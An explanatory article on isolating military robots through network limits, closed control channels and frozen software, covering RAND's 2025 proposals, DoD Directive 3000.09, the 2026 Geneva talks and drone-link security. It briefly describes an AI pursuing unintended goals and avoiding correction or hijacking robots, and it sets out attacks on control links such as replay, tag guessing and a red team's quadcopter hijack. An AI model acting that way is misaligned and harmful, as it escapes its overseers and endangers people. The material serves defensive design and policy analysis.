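# Isolating military robots: limits on network access, self-modification and communication as a safety measure

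## What does it mean to isolate a military robot?

A military robot is an uncrewed machine, armed or not, that has sensors, onboard computing and parts that move or fire. Armed forces use them to defuse bombs, scout, carry loads, guard sites and attack. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, cited news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007.

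Isolation is a proposal for keeping military robots safe by restricting them in three ways. The robot has no general network connection. People send it orders, including the order to stop, over one closed control channel, which accepts messages only from authorised senders and carries nothing else. The robot also cannot modify itself. Its software, goals and learned parameters (the numbers that a machine-learning system sets during training) stay the same until a person approves a change.

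The worry behind isolating military robots is about forty years old. In *Current Technical Research Issues of Autonomous Robots Employed in Combat*, Harmon and Gage (1984) pointed out that a compromised armed robot can leak information like any compromised computer, but can also injure friendly forces whose own systems are sound. Both worked at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory.

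### The parts of a robot

Douglas Gage followed this up with a short paper on security alone, *Security Considerations for Autonomous Robots*, meant to open the subject for machines that hardly existed yet. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *6th S&P 1985* (1985), lists the paper in the proceedings of a symposium in Oakland, California, on 22–24 April 1985, and the newest works it cites are from 1984. The report form attached to the Navy's copy gives the date as April 1988, which is too late.

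Gage's model of a robot has sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as wheels, arms or a gun) and processors between them. Communications are optional in the model. The sensors read the surroundings, the effectors change them, and the sensors then detect the change. Two bodies of data guide this loop: a world model, which is the robot's internal picture of its surroundings, and a goal structure, which represents the state of affairs its mission calls for. An enemy can attack either. In Gage's example, false commands corrupt the goals of an armed robot, while enemy troops disguised as friends corrupt its world model.

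Computer security in the 1980s dealt with who could read and write data. Gage argued that this approach fits robots badly because a robot has no users in the ordinary sense. It acts, and an enemy wants to make it act wrongly. Isolation can therefore protect every secret and still fail if the robot shoots at the wrong people.

Gage also assumed that far more data flows between a robot's sensors, processors and effectors than over its radio. If so, isolation closes the smaller channel and leaves the larger one open, since a robot must sense its surroundings to do its job. A modern robot that streams video carries more radio traffic than Gage probably had in mind, but most of it is outgoing.

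The more a military robot does on its own, the less it needs a radio link. Under remote control, a person steers and fires, and the machine is of little use once the link drops. Lin and colleagues do not count a remote-controlled toy car as a robot, but they do count a Predator drone, to the extent that it handles decisions such as navigation itself. The Pentagon sorts weapons into three levels, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can run the whole attack while a person watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The level depends on policy as well as hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out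 an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. US policy may be changing, since targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Remote control needs a good link all the time, supervision needs one that can at least carry the order to stop, and an autonomous weapon can work without one.

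### Three restrictions that come apart

Each of the three restrictions deals with something different, and a robot can have any one of them without the others, though people tend to mention them together.

Limiting network access restricts what a robot can connect to, but it does not stop the robot's own software from changing. Suppose engineers remove all of a robot's network connections but let its navigation software adjust its parameters after each patrol. This is online learning, which means the system learns while it is in use. After six months, the robot no longer drives the way it did when its testers approved it, even though nobody outside has altered it.

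The reverse case is a robot that is connected to an open network but has frozen software, meaning that its software and learned parameters stay fixed from approval until the next approved update. An intruder who gets onto the network may still be able to send the robot orders, and the unchanged code will carry them out.

A closed control channel limits who can give a robot orders and what else that channel can carry, but it does not secure any other connection the robot has. A robot with a well-encrypted radio for orders might also have a wireless card that its manufacturer uses for diagnostics. Conversely, a robot with no network connection might have a radio that obeys any transmitter on the right frequency.

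A ban on self-modification forbids lasting changes that a robot makes to its own software, parameters or goals without a person's approval. The robot can still update its world model from second to second, which it must do to avoid driving into things, and its goals can still change when an operator sends a new order. In a real machine, it may be hard to distinguish remembering something from learning from it.

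Some policy proposals already treat limits on network access, self-modification and communication as separate measures. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND research paper, lists possible rules for mobile robots in the United States. One would ban wireless reception except from authorised controllers, and another would require a secure wireless link for those controllers. A third would confine software updates to wired charging stations, and a fourth would bar highly general AI from creating or downloading a robot's control software without direct human authorisation. The paper covers hijacked robots within the country and explicitly excludes robots that an enemy state builds for war, so its list shows how the restrictions can be separated rather than what any army does.

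### A robot at a depot

In a hypothetical example, a tracked robot with a machine gun on a turret guards an ammunition depot. It patrols inside the fence at night while an operator watches from a guardhouse, and a second robot of the same model covers the far side. Robot sentries are an old idea. *ROBART II* (Everett and Bianchini, 1987) described a battery-powered autonomous sentry robot that Gage's laboratory used for research.

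Before anyone isolates it, the depot robot has seven paths in or out.

| Path | Direction | What it carries | Effect of the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network link | Both | Logs, maps, remote diagnostics, software | Limited network access removes it |
| Order radio | In | Orders, including "stop" | Stays; the closed control channel narrows it to authorised senders and to orders |
| Video return | Out | Camera pictures and status for the operator | Needs an exception, or its own send-only transmitter |
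| Satellite navigation | In | Signals for position and time | None of the three closes it |
| Cameras | In | Whatever stands in front of the robot | None of the three closes it |
| Maintenance port | Both | New software, maps and target data by cable; logs | Stays, as the update channel |
| Peer link | Both | Positions and sightings from the second robot | Limited network access removes it, if the limit covers links between robots |

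Any workable version of the proposal probably has to let a supervised robot send video. If the control channel carried only orders, the operator would have no pictures and could not tell a thief from a cook taking a short cut. If the video transmitter can only send, an intruder at least cannot use it to give the robot orders.

Read literally, the RAND ban on wireless reception would also rule out satellite navigation receivers. Yet the same list calls for receivers that respond to keep-away signals and others that trigger a safe shutdown. Vermeer and colleagues offer these rules as examples and not as a finished code, but a rule of "no reception" already needs several exceptions, most of them for safety.

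The ban on self-modification limits what incoming data can change in the robot, but it doesn't close any of the paths in the table. If someone drives the same lorry past the depot gate every night for a month, a robot that learns on duty might come to treat the lorry as part of the background. A robot with frozen software receives the same camera data, but it should handle the lorry on the thirtieth night much as it did on the first.

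The maintenance port has to stay open to somebody so that the robot can get repairs and new maps. Someone could also use it to plant hostile software before a mission, a possibility Gage raised in 1985. The robot's movements can also reveal information without passing through any connector. An intruder who sees the turret turn learns that the robot has detected them.

### Degrees of isolation

The depot robot could be set up at several points between fully connected and fully cut off. At the open end, the base network connects to the internet and the robot receives updates while on patrol. A closed military network isolates the robot more because outsiders have a harder time reaching it, although every other machine on that network remains a possible way in. A still more isolated robot has no network connection, only dedicated links for orders, video and contact with its partner.

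Full isolation goes further by removing the peer link, leaving only a single closed control channel, and allowing software updates only by cable while the robot is parked. RAND gives sensible reasons for using a cable: no update can go wrong during an operation, and outsiders have fewer chances to tamper with the software. Engineers might describe such a robot as having an air gap, meaning that no network connects it to the outside. The term overstates the robot's isolation, because it still receives the operator's orders by radio.

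At the far end of the scale, the robot has no link at all. The crew loads the orders, the robot leaves, and nobody can redirect it or call it back. Some fielded weapons can already work this way. According to Just Security, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives on it), can operate where its operators have no radio control, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data connection. This ability is useful against an enemy who jams radio signals by drowning them out. So the lack of a link doesn't by itself show caution, and jamming can also cut off a robot whose operators wanted to stay in contact.

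### Four dangers

Supporters of isolation hope to reduce four dangers, which differ enough that a restriction can help with one and do nothing for the next.

The obvious danger is takeover by an enemy. Someone outside the chain of command could get the depot robot to accept an order, or load their own software, and turn its gun on the guards. Harmon and Gage wanted proof that autonomous robots were secure against penetration before they were widely deployed in combat. Network limits and a closed control channel are meant to address this danger directly.

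A robot can develop a fault or change its behaviour unintentionally without an enemy being involved. Harmon and Gage treated reliability as a separate problem from security, and one of the failures they described is a robot that works exactly as designed, but whose designer and user had different ideas of the task. Hogge (1987), in *Computer Security For Mobile Robots*, counted accidental intrusion into a robot's hardware or software among the threats. Freezing the software guards against faults introduced after approval, but it also preserves any fault already present until the next update.

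A single failure can also spread through a fleet. One robot can pass it to another, as when the second depot robot acts on a false sighting that the first one sent it. Cutting the peer link stops that. But identical robots can fail in the same way without communicating, because they share the same flaw. Vermeer and colleagues worry about an attacker who exploits one vulnerability common to many robots and commands them all at once. Without a network, the attacker has to reach each robot separately, which makes the attack harder, though every robot still has the flaw.

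The fourth danger is an AI that works against its operators, pursuing goals its makers did not intend and possibly acting to avoid correction. If it runs on another computer and tries to seize robots, the defences are much the same as against a human enemy. It could also be the depot robot's own software. Filtering incoming messages then does little, but isolation can still limit which other machines the software reaches and whether it can rewrite itself. For this danger, RAND's list goes beyond the three restrictions and includes keeping highly general AI out of robot controllers altogether, using narrower software built for navigation and the task at hand instead.

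## Who has proposed isolating robots, and what do current rules require?

The most detailed recent rules for isolating robots come from the RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues, who wrote mainly about civilian machines. They worry that an attacker with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might hack many robots at once, or that an AGI might do it on its own. In one of their worst cases, robots and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles keep the emergency services out.

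### RAND's example policies

Vermeer and colleagues give nine example policies for mobile robots, most of which concern isolation. Two of them keep AGI away from robot controllers but would still allow an AGI to produce the onboard software. For example, an AGI might generate a narrow program for steering around obstacles, which a person would then approve for installation. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person can understand the program, which may be difficult if it is a large neural network.

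The ban on wireless reception would still let authorised controllers use an encrypted channel to direct robots away from hazards, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. It would also let passengers in a driverless car use wireless connections that do not touch the vehicle's own systems. Vermeer and colleagues also want controllers to use the encrypted channel on hijacked robots. That seems optimistic, since an intruder who has taken over a robot's software could probably make it ignore the channel.

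The rule that confines updates to wired charging stations would still let a robot's software change often. It is partly meant to ensure that robots get regular updates and urgent fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A robot that charges every night could get new software every night, but not during the working day.

The shutdown policy accounts for the fact that stopping is not always safe. A malfunctioning robot on the ground can usually halt where it is, but a drone needs a place to land or, failing that, a place to crash. Under RAND's policy, the robot should avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then move to a safe area and wait for repair. A receiver on the robot would pick up signals marking places to avoid, such as an oil refinery, and might also pick up signals marking where to shut down.

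The paper bases this on least functionality, a principle from cybersecurity. A hijacked system can do less harm if it lacks the means. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hacked Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, with a hacked humanoid robot. Designers would include only the hardware and software that the task needs, and regulators would ask them to justify anything more. A robot that never has to pick things up would have no arms, and one that needs little computing power would have too little to run a large AGI model, making it less useful to an attacker who has such a model. Isolation fits this principle, which would also rule out a radio that the robot does not need.

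The paper acknowledges several obstacles to a ban. People would first have to agree that it is necessary, and in most cases they may decide that the robots are worth the risk. Someone would then have to enforce it. Malicious builders could ignore the rules, honest ones could follow the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots in use. Even well-drafted rules would make robots less useful, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands tend to be the ones that make it useful. The paper concludes that a government could adopt few restrictions, if any, across all settings without giving up some economic benefit.

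### From civilian robots to armed ones

The paper is about hijacked robots within the United States. Vermeer and colleagues call for a ban on making or selling armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian use, even if armed forces may have them. They would keep AGI out of a delivery robot's controller, but their proposal leaves open the possibility of putting it into a military weapon. They don't argue that armies should have such weapons.

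Some of the rules would be fairly easy to apply to the depot robot. It already returns to base, so its crew could update it by cable, and an army has good reason to encrypt the radio link that carries the robot's orders. The rules might even be easier to enforce than they are for civilian robots, because an army owns its robots and can order its units to bring them in for inspection.

Other rules would fail or backfire in combat. RAND suggests a beacon that announces each robot's position and status to those nearby, which would help the enemy target it. If any suitable transmitter can send a keep-away signal that turns a robot back, the enemy will try to get one. If only authenticated transmitters can, the receiver becomes a second control channel that someone has to secure. A shutdown routine that sends a failing robot to a quiet spot and leaves it there could also let the enemy capture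 a working weapon.

The principle of least functionality only partly applies to military robots. Designers can make a civilian vacuum cleaner nearly harmless, but not a machine whose job is to shoot. They can still limit everything around the gun, such as the arc through which the turret can turn or the amount of ammunition on board. Restrictions are probably also harder for a commander to accept than for a civilian regulator, because the commander weighs safety against losing a battle rather than against economic growth.

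Harmon and Gage's 1984 demand for proof that combat robots were secure was about armed machines from the start. They set a standard and left engineers to decide how to meet it, whereas RAND's list prescribes particular means, such as a cable.

### The Pentagon's directive

American policy on armed robots is closer to the 1984 approach. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets standards for weapons but mostly does not specify how to meet them.

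A directive is an internal order that binds the department's offices, the armed services and commanders in the field. Congress did not pass it, it places no duty on any other country, and the department can rewrite it on its own authority. The department did so in January 2023, replacing the text from November 2012. The wording was still being debated in 2026, when Just Security published an argument against overhauling the definitions. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 is a separate document.

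The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they apply lethal force. It excludes mines, manually steered munitions and unarmed platforms, among other things, so it does not apply to many military robots. It covers the depot robot because of its machine gun. If the army replaced the gun with a searchlight, the directive would no longer apply, even though an intruder could still drive the robot into somebody.

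The U.S. Department of Defense requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering that match the possible consequences of the weapon attacking the wrong target or an outsider interfering with it. Testers must probe the weapon's cyber defences repeatedly. The rules do not require an air gap, so a developer could meet the standard with either a disconnected robot or a well-defended connected one. The department clearly expects to use connected robots, because the directive provides for "networked defense" by autonomous weapons located away from the installation they protect.

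Some of those networked weapons get a lighter approval process. Normally, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group of three officials must approve it before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. The extra review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, or for a supervised weapon that defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles.

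As long as an operator selects every target, the depot robot is semi-autonomous and goes through ordinary channels. If the engineers add a mode in which it selects and shoots intruders by itself, it needs the full senior review, because intruders are people and not materiel. How isolated the robot is may affect whether reviewers find it secure enough, but it does not change the kind of review required.

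The rules on stopping a weapon come closest to requiring a control channel. Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions, and the department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. For a robot on patrol, that seems to imply some kind of link. But designers choose the means, and a switch on the hull might meet the first requirement but be of little use to an operator two kilometres away.

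The directive does not contain a general ban on self-modification. It regulates changes to a weapon mainly by requiring retesting and new approval, and it also calls for people to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways.

The department's directive defines failure broadly, including software errors, enemy cyberattacks, sabotage in the supply chain, jamming and spoofing (sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a true one). Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The directive specifically rejects the goal of reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. The department therefore has to weigh isolation against whatever a connection adds to the mission.

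### What states agreed in Geneva

International agreement is more limited. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The treaty has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new measure, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

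In 2023, the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in a speech that it had adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the talks in the early hours of 5 September. Both are probably right, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock on the evening of the 4th. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

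According to the chair, the elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, applies to it. They require control and human judgment, and include measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The remaining elements concern responsibility and accountability.

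The description depends on what a weapon can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covered weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In the last hours before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's main function matters. If the depot robot had a mode for choosing its own targets, it would probably fit the description whenever the army used it, even with that mode switched off. Removing its network connection would not change whether it fits.

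Whether a weapon must keep a control channel depends largely on what "control and human judgment" means, and the delegations disagreed about that all week. One proposed wording would have required that people remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon operates. In practice, that would require a working link, or at least a weapon that stays within reach. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore objected that this requirement contradicts autonomy and that an air defence crew with seconds to react could not meet it. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment by designing the system, planning the mission and deciding to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage.

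In the same debate, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. People must instead control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, and they need to be able to anticipate and limit those effects. A commander could do some of that before launch by restricting the types of target, the area and the time. So on the ICRC's reading, a robot with no communications link isn't automatically unlawful, though the commander would have to be much surer in advance of what it will encounter.

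According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate explained her country's reading of the text shortly before adoption. She said that references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase of use, and that paragraph 36(d) leaves room for autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. This has some bearing on self-modification, since on her reading the machine acts within parameters that come from a person, but it leaves open whether the machine may learn new ways of acting within them.

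She also said that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that "must" in the text only restates duties each state already has. France had made a similar point the day before, reminding delegates that the text is not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one (United Nations transcript, 3 September).

To reach consensus, the chair also dropped an entire paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues. The cut is unfortunate for isolation because many of the relevant decisions, such as whether a robot has a second radio or accepts updates over the air, are made at the factory. Austria later complained that a few delegations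 had introduced sweeping changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down".

### Two more years

The Review Conference of the treaty's parties, which ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026, then gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the agreement creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on AP, reports.

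Some delegations rejected the verb "negotiate" and settled for "develop", the conference president told reporters, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

In September, Russia's delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing argument for further preventive bans or limits, and that such weapons could have humanitarian advantages. He agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Under that approach, a state could choose to isolate its robots, but other countries would have no say in the decision.

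The United States and Israel also opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to Reuters reporting cited by Khaama Press. But during the September talks, the United States had proposed wording for the draft's paragraph on which law applies, and Canada had supported it.

Seven states had asked the conference to open treaty negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Khaama Press puts support for binding rules at the conference at around 100 countries. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed an October resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. These figures measure different things, and none represented enough support to open negotiations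 under the consensus rule.

The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a house that soldiers are using may soon be a civilian home again. Such a treaty would ban the depot robot's autonomous mode, however well the army isolated the robot, because it targets people. The treaty might still allow an autonomous missile interceptor with a permanent network connection.

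The table compares these documents against the three restrictions. Only the first document contains actual isolation rules, so the table lists the closest provision from each of the others.

| Document | Status | Limited network access | Closed control channel | No self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer and colleagues, 2025 | Proposal, for robots in the United States | No wireless reception except from authorised sources | Compulsory encrypted link for authorised people | Updates only by cable; AGI may not create or download controllers without human authorisation |
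| U.S. Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Policy, binding within the department | Cybersecurity to suit the risk; networked weapons allowed | Clear procedures to deactivate; means left open | No general ban; retesting and, for some changes, new approval |
| Geneva elements, September 2026 | Proposal, adopted by consensus and not binding | General measures to reduce risk | Control and human judgment; Türkiye rejects a duty of constant direct control | On Türkiye's reading, autonomy within parameters that a person has authorised |
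| International humanitarian law | Law | No dedicated rule | No dedicated rule; on the ICRC's reading, people must control the weapon's effects | No dedicated rule; on the ICRC's reading, people must be able to anticipate the effects |

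## How is a control channel closed, and have closed channels held?

Neither RAND's list nor the Pentagon's directive specifies how to engineer a secure control channel. Encryption alone is not enough, because the robot could still carry out a forged order.

### One order, step by step

The operator at the depot notices a figure by the north gate and sends the robot to look. The guardhouse computer turns the order into a short message with the robot's number, a code for "go to waypoint" and the number of the waypoint. It adds a counter, which stands at 4,812 tonight and goes up by one with each order. It then encrypts the message with a secret key, calculates an authentication tag from the result and sends everything by radio. The robot checks the tag, decrypts the message, checks the counter and checks that the command is on its short list of permitted actions. If any check fails, it drops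 the message.

Encryption scrambles the order so that only someone with the key can read it. An enemy with a receiver can still tell that the guardhouse is transmitting, and that the robot set off two seconds later. Encryption also doesn't always stop an enemy from changing the order. Many ciphers combine the message bit by bit with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted order. An enemy who knows where the waypoint number is in the message can send the robot to a different gate without the key.

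The authentication tag lets the robot detect altered messages. It is a number that the guardhouse computer calculates from the message and a secret key, and the robot repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one bit, the two results almost certainly differ. A matching tag proves that the sender had the key, but not who the sender was. With the common kind of tag, the robot must hold the same key as the guardhouse, so an enemy who captures the robot may learn how to forge orders to every other robot that shares the key. Digital signatures avoid this because the robot needs only a public key, which can't be used to sign orders, but they make messages longer and require more computing.

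A tag alone doesn't stop someone from recording tonight's message with its tag and sending it again next week, when the robot should be nowhere near the north gate. The counter prevents this because the robot stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. A time stamp can do the same job. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how this works in MAVLink, an open message format that many small drones use. A signed message carries 13 extra bytes: a link number, a 48-bit time stamp that counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015, and a 48-bit tag. The time stamp must increase with every message on a link.

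The robot must also remember the last number when it is switched off. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, warns that most crews turn a vehicle off by pulling out the battery. The stored time stamp then usually reverts to its value from the day somebody last installed a key, which could let an enemy reuse orders sent since then. According to the manual, messages are also unencrypted, and anyone who gets the vehicle's memory card can read the key. Military radios may well handle these three problems better than hobbyist equipment, but their designers still have to solve them.

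Even with better memory, a counter does not always stop an enemy from delivering an order late. If the enemy jams an order while recording it, the robot never receives the original and will accept the recording an hour later, unless a newer order has arrived first. Orders therefore also need an expiry time, and the robot needs a trustworthy clock to check it.

The list of permitted commands limits the damage when every other protection has failed. The depot robot might accept "stop", "go to waypoint", "return to base", "turn the camera" and a few others. If the list has no command for moving the patrol boundary or installing software, even someone with the right key cannot do those things by radio. But the list doesn't prevent misuse of the commands it includes, so if "fire at the marked target" is on it, anyone with the key can order the robot to fire.

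The stop command is difficult to secure. If the robot obeys any stop signal, an enemy can halt it with a cheap transmitter and get past. If it accepts only signals with a valid tag, the crew may be unable to stop a moving, armed robot by radio when a key is lost or the guardhouse computer crashes. For a depot, the sensible compromise is probably to require a tag for stop orders sent by radio and to fit an ordinary red stop switch on the hull.

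### Guessing a tag

An enemy without the key can still guess the tag. An n-bit tag has 2^n possible values, so q random guesses succeed with a probability of about q/2^n, as long as that number is small. At 100 guesses a second, an enemy can make 360,000 guesses in an hour. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the enemy's chance of success against one robot in that hour is 360,000 divided by 4.3 billion, or about 0.008%.

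For a fleet, the important figure is the chance that an attack succeeds against at least one robot. If p is the chance of success against one robot, this chance for N robots is 1 − (1 − p)^N, assuming the enemy attacks each robot for the full hour. With 1,000 robots and a 32-bit tag, it is about 8%.

| Tag length | One robot, one hour | At least one of 1,000 robots, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 0.008% | about 8% |
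| 48 bits (as in MAVLink) | about 1 in 780 million | about 1 in 780,000 |
| 64 bits | about 1 in 51 trillion | about 1 in 51 billion |

If the attack on the fleet lasts a day, the 32-bit figure rises to about 87% while the 64-bit figure stays negligible, which justifies adding four bytes to each message.

The 8% is less alarming than it looks, because a lucky guess gets only one forged message accepted and doesn't reveal the key, so the next forgery needs just as much luck. If the order is also encrypted, an invented message will usually decrypt to something that isn't on the command list, so the enemy would do better to alter a recorded one. The robot should also detect 360,000 bad messages in an hour. It could ignore all messages for a minute after every five failures, which would make guessing hopeless. But the enemy could then keep the real operator out by sending five bad messages a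 minute, so a longer tag is the better defence.

All of this assumes that the method for calculating tags has no flaw and that the key is properly random. If the crew derives the key from a weak password, an enemy who has recorded one signed message can test millions of passwords against it on their own computer, without sending any wrong guesses to the robot.

### The Predator video

The best-known failure of a military drone link involved intercepted video, not forged orders. In December 2008, American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained video from US drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, which draws on a 2009 Wall Street Journal report. The video link was unprotected, and the militants had used SkyGrabber, a cheap program for picking up satellite downloads. Its developer said he had written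 it to catch music, films and other free content, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

The militants were only watching the video, though headlines called this hacking. A senior defence official, speaking anonymously, said there was no evidence that they had jammed the aircraft's signals or taken control, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The control channel apparently held, although it is unclear whether anybody with the necessary skill had tried to break into it. The intercepted video could still do harm by showing militants which buildings and roads the Americans were interested in.

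The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), suspected three reasons why the U.S. military sent surveillance video unencrypted: encrypting video was hard when engineers designed the Predator, keys are a nuisance to manage, and encryption costs money. Every aircraft and authorised viewer needs the right key, and the keys must be replaced whenever somebody loses a receiver. Bellovin also cited a CBS report that the Pentagon had known about the problem for at least ten years. AFP noted that adding encryption late was difficult because it meant upgrading several components of a decade-old system.

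The depot robot's video feed has the same weakness if its designers protect only the orders sent to the robot. An intruder who can watch the feed can tell when the camera is pointed away from them.

### A cable instead of a radio

Another way to close a channel is to replace radio with an optical fibre, a thin glass thread that carries orders to the robot and video back to the operator as pulses of light. An enemy has to reach the fibre or one of its ends to listen in or interfere.

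The war in Ukraine has led to the mass production of fibre-optic drones. Most of those used there are FPV (first-person view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera, usually into the target. A spool under the drone releases fibre as it flies. Accounts differ on when these drones were first used. 404 Media (2026) dates Russia's first use to 2023, while RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* says that Ukrainian troops first recorded them in combat in the Sumy region in autumn 2024. The Atlantic Council credits them with helping to make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable over seven months of fighting, before the Ukrainian withdrawal in March 2025. By April 2026 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was also adopting them, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

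Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that the usual range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres, though some teams flew much further. RUSI gives 50 kilometres as the longest cable on record.

Fibre works very well as a closed channel. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* calls disruption of the control link negligible and the risk of interception "virtually nonexistent". Many counter-drone systems also fail to notice the drone because there is no radio signal to detect. The battlefield evidence is strongest on jamming, since both armies accept real drawbacks to avoid it. The claim about interception is based more on how fibre works than on any test. An enemy could tap a fibre, but would have to find it and work on it while the drone is in the air.

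The drawbacks of fibre-optic drones are mostly physical. A longer cable needs a heavier reel, so the warhead must be lighter. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, adds that the drones are slower and harder to fly than ordinary ones, perform poorly in extreme weather and may damage their cable in flight. The canister also makes a drone easy to spot, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Supply is another problem. An officer of Ukraine's Khartiia unit told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state deliveries met at most about a third of demand, and that the rest came through subsidised online marketplaces, the unit's own budget or soldiers' own money. Fibre has also become more expensive as data centres compete for the same cable, and 404 Media judges the drones far less cost-effective in 2026 than three years earlier.

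Ground robots can use fibre too. The Moscow Times reports that in February 2025 Ukraine presented the Silkworm, a modular spool that fits both FPV drones and ground vehicles. Fibre would suit the depot robot less well than an attack drone, which flies one way and leaves its cable in a field. The robot circles the same fence every night, so it would drive over its own cable, wrap it round a lamp post or need a winch to take it back in. A cable that lies in the same place for months also gives an intruder time to tamper with it. Fibre is more practical if the robot stays close to one post, or for a single dangerous trip such as clearing a bomb.

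A fibre-optic cable secures only the path between the guardhouse and the robot. An intruder who controls the guardhouse computer can still send the robot orders over the cable.

### Walls inside the robot

The same problem exists at the robot's end. On many robots, the programs that handle the camera and drive the motors share a computer, and a flaw in one can give an intruder access to the other. At DEF CON, a hackers' conference, a contractor for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described how a red team (specialists paid to attack a system) had exploited a flaw in a quadcopter's video camera. From there, the team overwrote the encryption keys that protected the link to the ground station and flew the drone back to its own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Replacing the keys let the team make valid tags instead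 of having to guess them.

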